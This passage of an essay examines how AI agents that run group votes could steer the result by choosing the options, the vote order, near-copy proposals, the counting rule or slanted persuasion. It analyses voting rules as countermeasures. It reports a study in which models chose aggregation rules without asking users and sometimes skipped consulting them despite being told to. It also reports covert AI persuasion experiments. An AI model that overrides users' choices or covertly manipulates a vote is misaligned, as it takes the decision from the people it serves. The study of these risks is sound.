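The new option beats each of the others, so it wins before Ben's or Chloe's agent has read it. It may stop winning once they have read it, but that will be too late if the group's agent acts immediately.

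### Who writes the candidates

Low and colleagues also tested other ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten Habermolt discussions. Two AI judges read each user's notes and opinion, and compared each method's statement with one that a single model wrote from all the opinions at once. A method's score is the share of these comparisons it won, so the single model's score is 0.50 by definition.

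| Who writes the statements | How the winner is chosen | Score from GPT-5.4 mini | Score from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' agents, on the live platform | Schulze method | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Users' agents, on the live platform | A different ranking method | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| One model, which writes 15 for the agents to rank | The different ranking method | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Users' agents, told to start from their own user's view | The different ranking method | 0.20 | 0.37 |
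| One model, which writes a single specific statement | No ranking | 0.26 | 0.87 |

Changing how the platform counted the rankings made little difference, but replacing the agents' statements with ones written by a single model made a large difference. That fits the argument that who writes the options can matter more than the voting rule.

This comparison doesn't show that users are safer when their own agents write the statements, because the instructions differed too. On the live platform, the users' agents had to look for common ground, while the single model had to write 15 statements that took different directions and appealed to different coalitions. When the users' agents had to start from their own user's view, their statements scored as badly as the single model's. The instructions may therefore explain the gap better than who wrote the statements, and on most platforms the operator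 writes the instructions.

The scores are also uncertain. The judges gave the single specific statement 0.26 and 0.87, so one rated it much worse than the baseline and the other much better. Nobody asked the users which statement they preferred.

The live platform's winning statements were also too vague. Judges rated their concreteness 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a finished policy). Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that bland statements win. If the neighbours' agents agreed on "keep the house in good repair", nobody would object, but the agent carrying out the decision could choose between a €1,000 patch and a €10,000 roof.

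The Habermas Machine, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, relies even more on prediction. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. The Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
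5. The members see the winner, or a few of the best drafts, and write criticisms. The machine then revises the statement in the same way.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the simulated election contributed most to this success. This is consistent with the Habermolt result, because choosing among many drafts can help a great deal even if the voting rule used to choose matters little.

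The simulated election is also a form of gatekeeping, because members never see most of the drafts. If the second model mispredicts Ben's preferences, it may reject the draft he would have liked best, and he can't object because he never sees it. The original design also didn't ensure that the drafts covered the group's range of views; it only prevented exact duplicates. The machine represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their numbers at first, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism.

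An AI that writes options can also weaken a gatekeeper by suggesting choices the gatekeeper left out. Fish, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Generative Social Choice* that voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could not choose a compromise between staying in the European Union and a clean break, even if it would have been more popular. A language model could have drafted such a compromise. If someone offers the neighbours only a full roof replacement or nothing, an agent could suggest replacing just the half that leaks.

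Fish and colleagues proved a guarantee that also covers statements nobody has written. Suppose a model has to represent 100 people with five statements. It looks for the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20, judged by the least satisfied of them, then sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with the rest. At the end, there is no group of 20 who would all rate some other statement higher than any of them rates the statement they got.

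The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and correctly predicts how satisfied everyone will be. A biased model would do the most damage in those two tasks, so the guarantee can't protect people from bias. The model did well in a trial on abortion policy, where 84 of 100 people who had not supplied the original opinions said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But the trial used five different statements, and an agent with one roof to repair can't act on all five.

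### Choosing the rule, and whether to ask

Even if people write their own options and rate them honestly, an agent still has to combine the ratings. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, examined what three language models do when two users want a joint recommendation and reasonable rules disagree. In one case, the users rated five options from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
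|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, but the first user would hate it. Option D gives the less happy user a better result than any other option would. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of the two is fairer.

Du collected 18,000 responses, most of them to conflicts like this one. When the users didn't say who should choose the rule, the models picked an option without asking in 93% to 98% of the conflicts. When the users said they wanted to make the trade-off themselves, the models almost never picked one. Instead, they explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to choose. When the users left the choice to the models, the models always picked an option.

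The difference between the last two conditions isn't surprising, because the instructions spelled out what to do. The first condition is more worrying, because it resembles ordinary use. Two people who ask an agent where to eat probably won't think to tell it who chooses the rule, and the agent will usually choose one without telling them there was a choice.

The models also chose differently. This is how often they picked the option with the highest sum after the users had left the choice to them:

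| Model | Ratings generated at random | Real film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81.0% | 86.0% |

Two groups with the same wishes could therefore get different decisions because their operators use different models. The models could do the arithmetic, and got all 1,500 answers right when Du told them which rule to use. But they didn't follow a fixed policy, since repeating an identical request changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases.

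An agent can also influence a decision by judging what needs a vote. In some of Du's cases, the users had different favourites but both rules picked the same option. The users again said they wanted to make any trade-off themselves, and that the model should consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. Claude went ahead without asking in 65% of these cases, Qwen in 20% and GPT in 1%. GPT's caution is defensible, because a third rule might have picked something else. An operator could therefore change how often its users get a say by switching models, even with the same instructions.

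Du's test covers two users with explicit ratings and a single exchange. A real group's wishes are usually vaguer, which leaves the agent more to interpret. But people in a longer conversation would have more chances to object.

### When companies asked the public

AI companies have faced the same problem when they asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* and a paper of the same name by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise. Two years later, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge a chatbot's answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the results.

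| Step | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | The organisers wrote 21 example rules, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own | OpenAI chose the requests, and AI models wrote four answers to each |
| What the public did | Submitted 1,127 statements and voted on them | Ranked the answers, gave reasons and wrote criteria for judging them |
| Filtering | Moderators kept 275 statements, and a measure of agreement cut the list further | Internal reviewers adopted some changes and set others aside |
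| Final wording | The organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them for training | A model or a researcher drafted the changes |

Huang and colleagues think the 21 examples made little difference, because participants soon had hundreds of other statements to vote on. That is a good argument about how people voted, but a weaker one about what they wrote. The organisers added the examples because participants in trial runs without them often submitted off-topic statements. In showing participants what a rule looks like, the examples may also have suggested what it should be about.

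The cut-off had a clearer effect. The software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement that 85% of both groups supported would score 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, almost exactly the cut-off. With 95% in one group and 75% in the other, it would score 0.71 and miss. The organisers arrived at 0.72 by counting 95 ideas in Anthropic's own rules and taking the most widely accepted public statements until they had the same number. They did this because they knew the training method worked with a text of about that length, not because they thought 0.72 was the right level of agreement. If Anthropic's own rules had been shorter, fewer of the public's ideas would have been included.

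Even a rule that survived could have little effect. Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own, using the same requests for both. It later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's rules may not have applied to any of the requests. The public still had some influence. Only about half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other in a test of social stereotypes.

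OpenAI's participants ranked answers rather than voting on rules, and OpenAI inferred which rules they would want. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. This is weak evidence of how people would judge requests that OpenAI didn't select, and the company acknowledges that its selection shaped the feedback. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The reviewers rejected some popular changes for reasons that a person ranking individual answers might not consider, such as the risk of mass manipulation, but participants had no way to overrule those decisions.

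### Changing minds instead of options

An agent that can't get the result it wants by writing the options could try to change what people want instead. Language models are good at persuading people who take the time to talk with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that these models outperform standard campaign advertisements.

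Persuading people secretly is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, it argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

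One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When it did come up, the remarks were short, and people who had more such conversations were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

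This is reassuring about a general-purpose chatbot, but less so about an agent that runs votes, which has to discuss the roof with the neighbours before they can vote on it. In a smaller test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account and others a more positive one. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted interview before a ballot might therefore work better than occasional hints, though opinions on a roof may be easier or harder to move than opinions on social media.

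## Countermeasures that change how votes are taken and counted

Some voting rules take away an agenda setter's power over the vote itself, though none can stop an agent from persuading voters. The easiest power to remove is control over the order of the votes. If the neighbours rank all the options on one ballot, a computer can work out every head-to-head result from their rankings, so there is no series of votes to arrange.

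### Ranking all the options at once

A Condorcet method picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With Chloe's second ranking, every such method picks patching the roof as the agent's instruction, and an operator that would rather sell the €10,000 roof can't change the result by reordering the options.

The methods differ in how they deal with cycles. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

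| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs, a method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, resolves the cycle in three steps:

1. List the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest. Here C beats A by seven votes, B beats C by three, and A beats B by one.
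2. Go down the list and accept each result, unless it would complete a cycle with the results already accepted. Here the first two stand and the third drops out.
3. Choose the option that no accepted result places below another. This is B.

The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, also chooses B. It compares chains of wins between options, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. B ranks above A because B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of three, while A's direct win over B has a strength of one. B also ranks above C because B's direct win over C is stronger than C's chain to B, through A, which has a strength of one.

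The choice of method can still decide the result. On the same ballots, C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices, C goes out first and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. An operator that picked the method after seeing the ballots could get any of the three options, so the group needs to settle the method before voting starts.

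Small groups also need a rule for ties. In the neighbours' original cycle, every result is two votes to one, so there is no weakest result to drop. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version of ranked pairs in which one voter's ranking decides which of several equal results comes first. If that voter is Ana, the method starts with the two results that involve her favourite, doing nothing. Doing nothing beats the patch, and a new roof beats doing nothing. The third result would complete the cycle, so the method drops it, and the agent buys the new roof, which is Ana's last choice. If Ben or Chloe broke the tie instead, they would also get their last choice. An operator that knew the rankings could therefore get any outcome it liked by choosing the tie-breaker.

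Ranked ballots don't prevent gatekeeping. If the agent never lists the patch, voters can only choose between doing nothing and a new roof, even with the best Condorcet method. Ranked ballots also take more effort to fill in, and they give the operator everybody's full rankings, which a setter needs for most of the other tricks. The counting software could report only the winner and delete the rankings, but then the neighbours couldn't check the count.

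### Keeping the list but comparing every pair

A group that wants to keep voting from an ordered list could use the full-amendment procedure, which Yang studied alongside the amendment and successive procedures. It chooses the first option on the list that beats every later option in a head-to-head vote. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, always wins. Compared with either of the other two procedures using the same order, it chooses the same winner or an option that beats that winner head-to-head.

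This helps less than it sounds. In the neighbours' original cycle, the order "do nothing, patch, replace" now leads to the patch, whereas sincere voters under the amendment procedure would have bought the new roof. But each of the three options still wins in two of the six possible orders, so the setter can still get any of them. The setter can even make the neighbours overpay for the €12,000 roof again by using the order "€10,000 roof, patch, do nothing, €12,000 roof". Each option loses to the next, so the €12,000 roof wins.

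Twenty options may need up to 190 comparisons, against 19 under the amendment procedure. Yang also found that a computer can quickly work out which options to remove to make a particular one win, though working out which to add is hard in the worst case. A group that has compared every pair might as well use ranked pairs, where the order doesn't matter.

### Rules that copies cannot upset

A restaurant listed twice lost under one rule and won under another. Tideman's remedy, also from 1987, was a condition called independence of clones. Under a clone-proof rule, removing one of a set of clones never changes whether the winner comes from that set or whether a given option outside it wins.

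Split votes of this kind have decided real elections. In 1934 Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon and then ran as an independent. He and the Republican candidate got 182,442 votes between them, and the Democrat won with 116,677. Berker and colleagues show the mechanism with 12 voters, where A1 and A2 are clones:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
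|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the group gets B, with four votes. Without A2 on the ballot, A1 would have had five and won. Instant runoff chooses A1 either way, because it removes A2 first and passes those two votes to A1. Other common rules vary:

| Rule | Is it clone-proof? |
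|---|---|
| Most first choices wins | No, clones split their support |
| Fewest last places wins | No, clones share out the last places, which helps them |
| Borda count | No |
| Instant runoff | Yes |
| Schulze method | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes, if one voter's ranking breaks ties |

Clone-proof rules can still choose the wrong clone. In the example, instant runoff picks A1 even though nine of the 12 voters prefer A2. If A1 and A2 are the same patch from two roofers, an operator with a stake in one of the firms would care more about which roofer is chosen than about anything else on the ballot.

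Berker and colleagues describe a stricter condition: a rule must first choose the best set of clones and then the best option within it. Most of the clone-proof rules they examined fail it, including the Schulze method. Ranked pairs meets it when one voter breaks ties, but that voter then has more say than the others. They also show that any rule that treats all options alike can be made to meet the condition by running it first on the sets of clones and then again within the winning set.

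People also have to believe in the protection before it changes how they behave. Some American elections use a clone-proof count, yet the major parties still hold primaries to choose a single candidate. Berker and colleagues suggest this may be because voters and candidates don't trust the rule. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) sets a formal test for how easy the protection is to see. Instant runoff and ranked pairs, which both proceed in rounds, pass the test, but the Schulze method fails it.

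### Near-copies in AI training

Two versions of a plan are clones only if no voter ranks another option between them. If even one voter does, the guarantee no longer applies. An AI agent that drafts ten versions of a proposal will mostly produce near-copies that don't meet this definition.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, examined the same problem in the scores that companies use to train language models. They proved that under the standard method, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores. Their alternative weights each answer according to how much of the range of possible answers lies closest to it.

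Suppose the answers are monthly budgets between €0 and €100, and the sample contains €20 and €80. Each is the nearest answer to half of the range, so each has a weight of 0.5. If somebody adds €82, the weights become 0.50 for €20, 0.31 for €80 and 0.19 for €82. The two high budgets share the weight that €80 had before, so the near-copy adds no weight to the high end. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method is robust to near-copies. In a test with AI models as judges, near-copies also changed its scores much less than those of the standard method.

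The protection depends on how someone defines similarity, as Halpern and colleagues point out. If the range ran from €0 to €200 instead, the two high budgets would together have three quarters of the weight. For written answers, the developer must choose how to measure the distance between texts, and two plans that differ only in which roofer gets the job could count as nearly identical. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore decide which proposals compete as separate options.

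### Asking for more than a majority

Many groups require two thirds or three quarters of the vote for important decisions. A high enough threshold makes cycles impossible. Suppose *q* of *n* voters must agree before one option can beat another. At most *n* − *q* voters disagree with each result, so in a cycle of *k* options, at most *k*(*n* − *q*) voters can disagree with any part of it. If that is fewer than *n*, at least one voter agrees with every step and must prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent ranking allows. A cycle therefore needs at least

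*n*/(*n* − *q*)

options, rounded up. This is the Nakamura number, after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, who proved a more general result in 1979. With 100 voters it looks like this:

| Votes needed | Nakamura number | Number of options that can never cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 75 | 4 | 3 |
| 80 | 5 | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |

The number is little use for a thermostat, which has unlimited settings. For decisions on *d* numerical scales, Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 that a stable point always exists if a change needs more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the votes, which is more than two thirds for two scales and more than three quarters for three. The result assumes that the possible settings form a bounded region without gaps or dents and that voters' preferences are suitably regular.

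The reason is easiest to see with two scales and voters who judge each setting by its distance from their favourite. If a point lies within the area enclosed by a group's favourites, no move away from it can benefit everyone in the group. A point is therefore stable if it lies within that area for every group large enough to pass a change. A theorem in geometry guarantees such a point if any three of these groups have a voter in common, which they do whenever each group leaves out fewer than a third of the voters. Two of the three neighbours leave out exactly a third, so only a unanimity rule would guarantee a stable setting for the garden and the stairwell.

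Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found a much lower threshold in 1988 for large groups with some measure of agreement. If voters judge by distance and their favourites lie evenly across a region without gaps or dents, no proposal can win more than

1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*

of the vote against the average of all the favourites. This is 50% for one scale, 55.6% for two and 57.8% for three. It never exceeds 63.3% however many scales there are, so a 64% rule makes the average safe. Their result also covers uneven distributions, as long as voters don't fall into separate camps. It doesn't cover the neighbours, since any two of them already make up 67% of the vote.

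The drawback of a high threshold is that it protects the default, which shifts power from whoever writes the proposals to whoever sets the default. In the cleaning example, Ana wants to spend €30, Ben €50 and Chloe €90. If the default is €0, unanimity helps the neighbours. The operator could get €100 under majority rule, but only €60 if all three must agree, because Ana would refuse anything higher. But suppose the operator can also choose the default and sets it at €100. Under majority rule, Ana could propose €30, and Ben would vote for it. Under unanimity, she couldn't get the budget below €80, because Chloe prefers €100 to anything under €80.

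Thresholds also fail against a setter who can hand out money or favours in real time. Ali and colleagues showed that the number of rounds this setter needs is again the Nakamura number. A cycle must have enough steps for every voter to disagree with at least one, and the setter needs enough rounds to take from every voter once. Raising the threshold from 51 to 75 votes out of 100 means the setter needs only one more round. If some votes count for more than others, the setter never needs more rounds than there are voters. Only a veto stops this, but it also lets one person keep a bad default in place for everybody.

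### One scale at a time

To choose a single number, the neighbours don't need proposals. The agent can ask each of them for an amount and spend the median, €50. There is then no default, and the operator can't make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the neighbours only want a result close to their own figures, none of them gains by exaggerating. Averages don't have this property, as Conitzer and colleagues note. The average of the three amounts is about €57, but Chloe could raise it to her own €90 by claiming to want €190.

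Kenneth Shepsle showed in 1979 how a similar idea can stabilise decisions on several scales. Legislatures often divide their work among committees and allow only amendments on the subject at hand, so each vote changes one thing. The neighbours' favourite garden budgets are €0, €300 and €600, and their favourite stairwell temperatures are 15, 15 and 20 °C. With both settings at their medians, €300 and 15 °C, no majority wants to change either one alone.

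A majority, Ana and Chloe, would prefer €200 and 16 °C, but the rule doesn't let them propose both changes together. The ban on combined changes also stops the operator from selling its premium service by bundling it with the garden and the heating. But the ban may also block bargains that all the neighbours want. Suppose Ana wants to spend €300 on the garden, Ben €300 on the bicycle rack and Chloe €300 on the hallway, and each wants to spend nothing on the other two items. The median for each item is €0, but if they judge by distance, all three would rather spend €100 on each.

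The other drawback is that somebody has to define the scales. Suppose each degree above 15 °C costs about €100 a month, and the agent asks two different questions: how much to spend on the garden and heating together, and how much more to spend on the garden than on heating.

| | Total | Garden minus heating |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | €0 | €0 |
| Ben | €600 | €600 |
| Chloe | €800 | −€200 |
| Median | €600 | €0 |

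The neighbours now spend €300 on the garden and €300 on heating, and the stairwell is at 18 °C instead of 15 °C. Nobody has changed their mind, and both pairs of questions are sensible. An operator that earns commission on heating would ask about the total. It could also reintroduce the bundle as a single scale called "service level", on which each step up cuts the garden budget, warms the stairwell and adds €100 for the premium service.

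Even with fixed scales, the order of the questions can matter if a voter's preference on one question depends on the outcome of another. If Chloe wants a warmer stairwell only when the garden is cheap, her answer about heating depends on whether the group has already voted on the garden.

### Letting chance decide

When majority preferences form a cycle, any fixed choice overrules a majority that prefers another option. The group could instead choose at random, with odds that depend on the votes. A maximal lottery is one way to set those odds. It is defined by a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option wins the head-to-head vote collects the margin of victory from the other. A player who picks options using the maximal lottery's odds never loses on average, whatever the other player does.

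With three options in a cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23-voter example, C beats A by seven votes, B beats C by three and A beats B by one, so B gets a chance of 7/11, A 3/11 and C 1/11. In the neighbours' original cycle, each option gets one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always wins.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that this is the only rule that blocks two kinds of manipulation, given some basic conditions. First, adding variants of one option never changes another option's chance, which extends the strict condition on clones to odds. Second, if two separate groups of voters would choose the same odds, they still choose them when they vote together, so a planner can't change such a result by splitting the electorate. No rule without chance can block both. Their proof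 treated the electorate as proportions, and Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to a definite number of voters. The odds are also quick to compute, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

Near-copies remain a weakness. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding one can change the odds however close the copy is, and the change can be large. Suppose 100 owners vote on whether to patch or replace their roof, and 51 prefer the patch, so it wins with certainty. The agent then adds a second patch with slightly different tiles. Sixty owners like these tiles better, but two of the original 51 dislike them enough to prefer replacing the roof. The second patch now beats the first by 60 to 40, the first beats the replacement by 51 to 49, and the replacement beats the second patch by 51 to 49. With margins of 20, two and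 two, the replacement's chance of winning rises from zero to five in six. An agent that knew its owners' tastes in tiles could add the second patch deliberately to get this result.

Many people would also object to leaving a serious decision to chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery for the American presidency would be highly controversial, and they think chance is more acceptable where a group decides often and each decision matters little, such as where to have lunch. Luck evens out over many lunches, but a single draw about a roof could cost €10,000, and a cautious owner may reasonably prefer the certainty of a patch to a gamble with better odds.

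Chance would affect the outcome mostly when the list of options is long. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options but 59% with 50.

Some decisions don't need a random draw, because the group can treat the odds as shares of time or money. If the neighbours can't agree on which of three charities should get the building's donation, each charity can have a third. A similar method for language models trains the model to do as well as possible against every rival way of answering, rather than scoring each answer. When preferences form a cycle, the ideal result is a model that chooses among answers using the odds of a maximal lottery.

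When the group does need a random draw, the operator could run it in private and announce whichever result it liked, and the neighbours couldn't tell from a single draw whether the result was real. They would be safer rolling a die together.

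## Countermeasures that change who may propose

Even the best voting rule can only select from the options on the ballot. Other remedies keep the same counting method but change who writes the options, who filters them and what voters see next to them.

### Letting anyone add an option

In the cleaning example, the operator got €100 a month because nobody else could propose another amount. If all three neighbours can add amounts to a ranked ballot, Ben adds €50, which beats every other amount head-to-head. The operator can still propose €100, but it will lose to €50 however bad the default is.

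This works because a Condorcet winner exists and somebody can propose it. In *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006) studied groups whose members take turns making proposals, with each winning proposal becoming the new default. If enough members get a turn, the group chooses the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. When members are dividing money or local projects, no Condorcet winner exists, and the last proposer is a dictator or close to it under fairly weak conditions.

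The neighbours' original cycle shows how this can happen. Suppose the default is the patch, and voters look ahead. If only Chloe may propose, and only once, she gets "do nothing", her second choice, because nothing else beats the patch. Now suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe make one proposal each, in that order. Ana can't change the result. Ben proposes doing nothing, which he likes least. If it passes, Chloe will propose a new roof and win. If it fails, she will propose doing nothing and win. Ben and Chloe both prefer the new roof to doing nothing, so they pass Ben's proposal, and Chloe gets her first choice. She gains because the others had a turn too. If Ana or Ben went last, they would get their own favourite instead.

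Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) warned in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* that reforms meant to include more people can concentrate power in the last proposer. The result can even leave everyone else worse off than if the group had done nothing. A group can avoid having a last proposer by collecting all the options first and then ranking them on one ballot.

### Who filters the flood

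Madrid's city council has let residents post proposals on a website, Decide Madrid, since 2015. A proposal goes to a public vote if 1% of residents support it within a year. According to The GovLab's *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022), residents had submitted 28,000 proposals, and the city had carried out one.

*Interactive Discovery System for Direct Democracy* (2018) reports that two proposals reached the threshold in the first year, both posted on the day the site opened. They had little competition at first and the most time to collect support that year. Later proposals had to compete with thousands of others, many of them near-copies. The GovLab found many calls for stricter fines for people who don't clean up after their pets, and warned that such duplicates could split support so that none reached the threshold.

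Nobody can read 28,000 proposals, so whoever sorts the list has some of the power that the gatekeeper lost. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, found that platforms rarely explain why they chose their sorting method. The obvious methods all have problems:

- If the newest proposals come first, people can get attention by posting copies of the same proposal every other day, or by waiting until just before the deadline.
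- If the proposals with the most likes come first, a large group can fill the first page. Suppose 60 owners like all 20 proposals about the garden, and 40 owners like all 20 about the lift. A first page of 20 proposals will then be entirely about the garden. Old proposals also have an advantage, because more people have seen them.
- If each user sees a random order, nobody can game it, but users spend much of their time on proposals that almost nobody wants, and they can't help a good one get noticed.

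Software could also merge similar proposals, as The GovLab recommends, but then its designers decide which proposals count as similar. Summaries may also reward exaggeration. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a hypothesis and gives examples, including a common way of sorting opinions into clusters.

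The neighbours' cleaning budgets show how it could work. Suppose software sorts the three amounts into the two tightest groups and puts each group's average on the ballot. With honest answers of €30, €50 and €90, the averages are €40 and €90, and €40 wins. If Ana, who wants €30, claims to want €11, the software still groups her with Ben, but their average falls to €30.50. That also wins, and it is only €0.50 more than she wanted.

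### Screening by moderators, signatures and tokens

DAOs usually screen proposals in stages. At Botto, an idea starts in an open chat, then goes through the moderators' review and a week of debate. Botto's guide limits the moderators' power in some ways. They make their suggestions in public, and the author can reject them but should record disagreements under "Cons". After the debate, the team locks the text so that nobody can add to it during the vote. But a proposal still needs a number from the moderators to go forward.

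It is hard to tell from the results whether such screening improves proposals or suppresses them. Balietti and colleagues cite a study of three early DAO platforms where about 75% to 90% of proposals passed. Moderators could produce that rate by removing only hopeless ideas or by removing everything they disliked.

A group could let an author bypass the moderators with enough signatures, say from 5% of members. But one person might open 50 accounts and sign 50 times. Decide Madrid guards against this by counting support only from users it has verified as residents. Most DAOs count tokens instead of people, so a member who spreads 1,000 tokens over 50 accounts still has 1,000 tokens. That removes the reason to open extra accounts, but it lets a rich member meet the threshold alone. To prevent both problems, a group has to check who its members are.

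### Drawing the proposer by lot

Choosing proposers by lottery avoids both a flood of proposals and a permanent gatekeeper. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) examined a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes an option, and everybody votes between it and the previous winner. Only the last winner takes effect. The model assumes that the options lie on one scale and that an outcome twice as far from a member's favourite is four times as bad for that member.

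With one round, the lottery only replaces one setter with another. If the default for the cleaning budget is €0, Ana would get €30 approved, Ben €50 or Chloe €90, depending on who is chosen. With two rounds, the first proposer has to worry about the second, who can move the budget to the other side of Ben's €50, up to the same distance away. Suppose Chloe, who wants €90, goes first:

| Chloe proposes | Result if Ana goes second | If Ben does | If Chloe does | Her average distance | Her average squared distance |
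|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €50 | €50 | €50 | €40 | 1,600 |
| €60 | €40 | €50 | €60 | €40 | 1,667 |
| €90 | €30 | €50 | €90 | €33 | 1,733 |

Chloe does best by proposing €50, which no later proposer can change. Ana proposes €50 by the same reasoning, and Ben wants it anyway. All three then vote for it, because the alternative is a gamble between €30, €50 and €90.

This depends on how much people dislike large misses. If every euro mattered equally to Chloe, she would look at the average distance and gamble on €90.

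Gersbach and Valkanova prove a general version for a large electorate whose spread of favourites is public and not too irregular. Before the last round, members propose the median voter's favourite unless they and the current default are both far out on the same side. At most half of the members are that far out. If the group holds *T* rounds, the chance that it ends up with the median voter's favourite is therefore at least

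1 − (1/2)^(*T* − 1)

which is over 96.8% with six rounds. In a reasonably balanced electorate, two rounds are enough. Gersbach and Valkanova suggest the procedure for DAOs and citizens' assemblies, though they did not test it on people. A DAO would also have to stop members from buying extra chances. If Chloe opened eight more accounts, she would hold nine of the neighbours' 11 tickets.

The proof covers only choices along a single scale, and a lottery restrains proposers much less when they divide money. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) models groups that stop voting as soon as a proposal passes. Suppose the three neighbours are dividing €10,000, don't mind waiting, and are equally likely to propose next. If Ana's proposal fails, each can expect a third of the money on average, so she offers Ben €3,333 and keeps €6,667. In this model the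 first proposer always keeps more than half.

If the group learns one round ahead who will propose next, the first proposer can keep everything. Suppose any proposer can keep at least two thirds, and waiting a round makes money worth 10% less. Ana proposes now, and everyone knows Ben is next. Chloe can expect at most a third from Ben, which is worth 30% to her today, so Ana can win her vote with 30% and keep 70%. But then every proposer can keep at least 70%, so Chloe can expect at most 30% from Ben, worth 27% today, and Ana can keep 73%. Repeating the argument brings Ana's share to 100%. An agent that runs such a lottery should therefore draw each proposer only after the previous vote, using a method the owners can check.

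### Giving up a vote to make a proposal

In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2026) suggests letting each member either make a proposal or vote, but not both. The members who chose to vote then decide among the proposals by majority, unless there is only one, which takes effect automatically.

Gersbach proves that when a group has an odd number of members and single-peaked preferences on one scale, there is only one equilibrium, in which the median voter alone makes a proposal. In the cleaning example, Ben proposes €50. If Chloe also proposed €90, only Ana would still have a vote, and she would choose €50. If Ana instead proposed €30, only Chloe would still have a vote, and she would also choose €50. Ben won't withdraw, because if nobody makes a proposal, the group gets a random amount.

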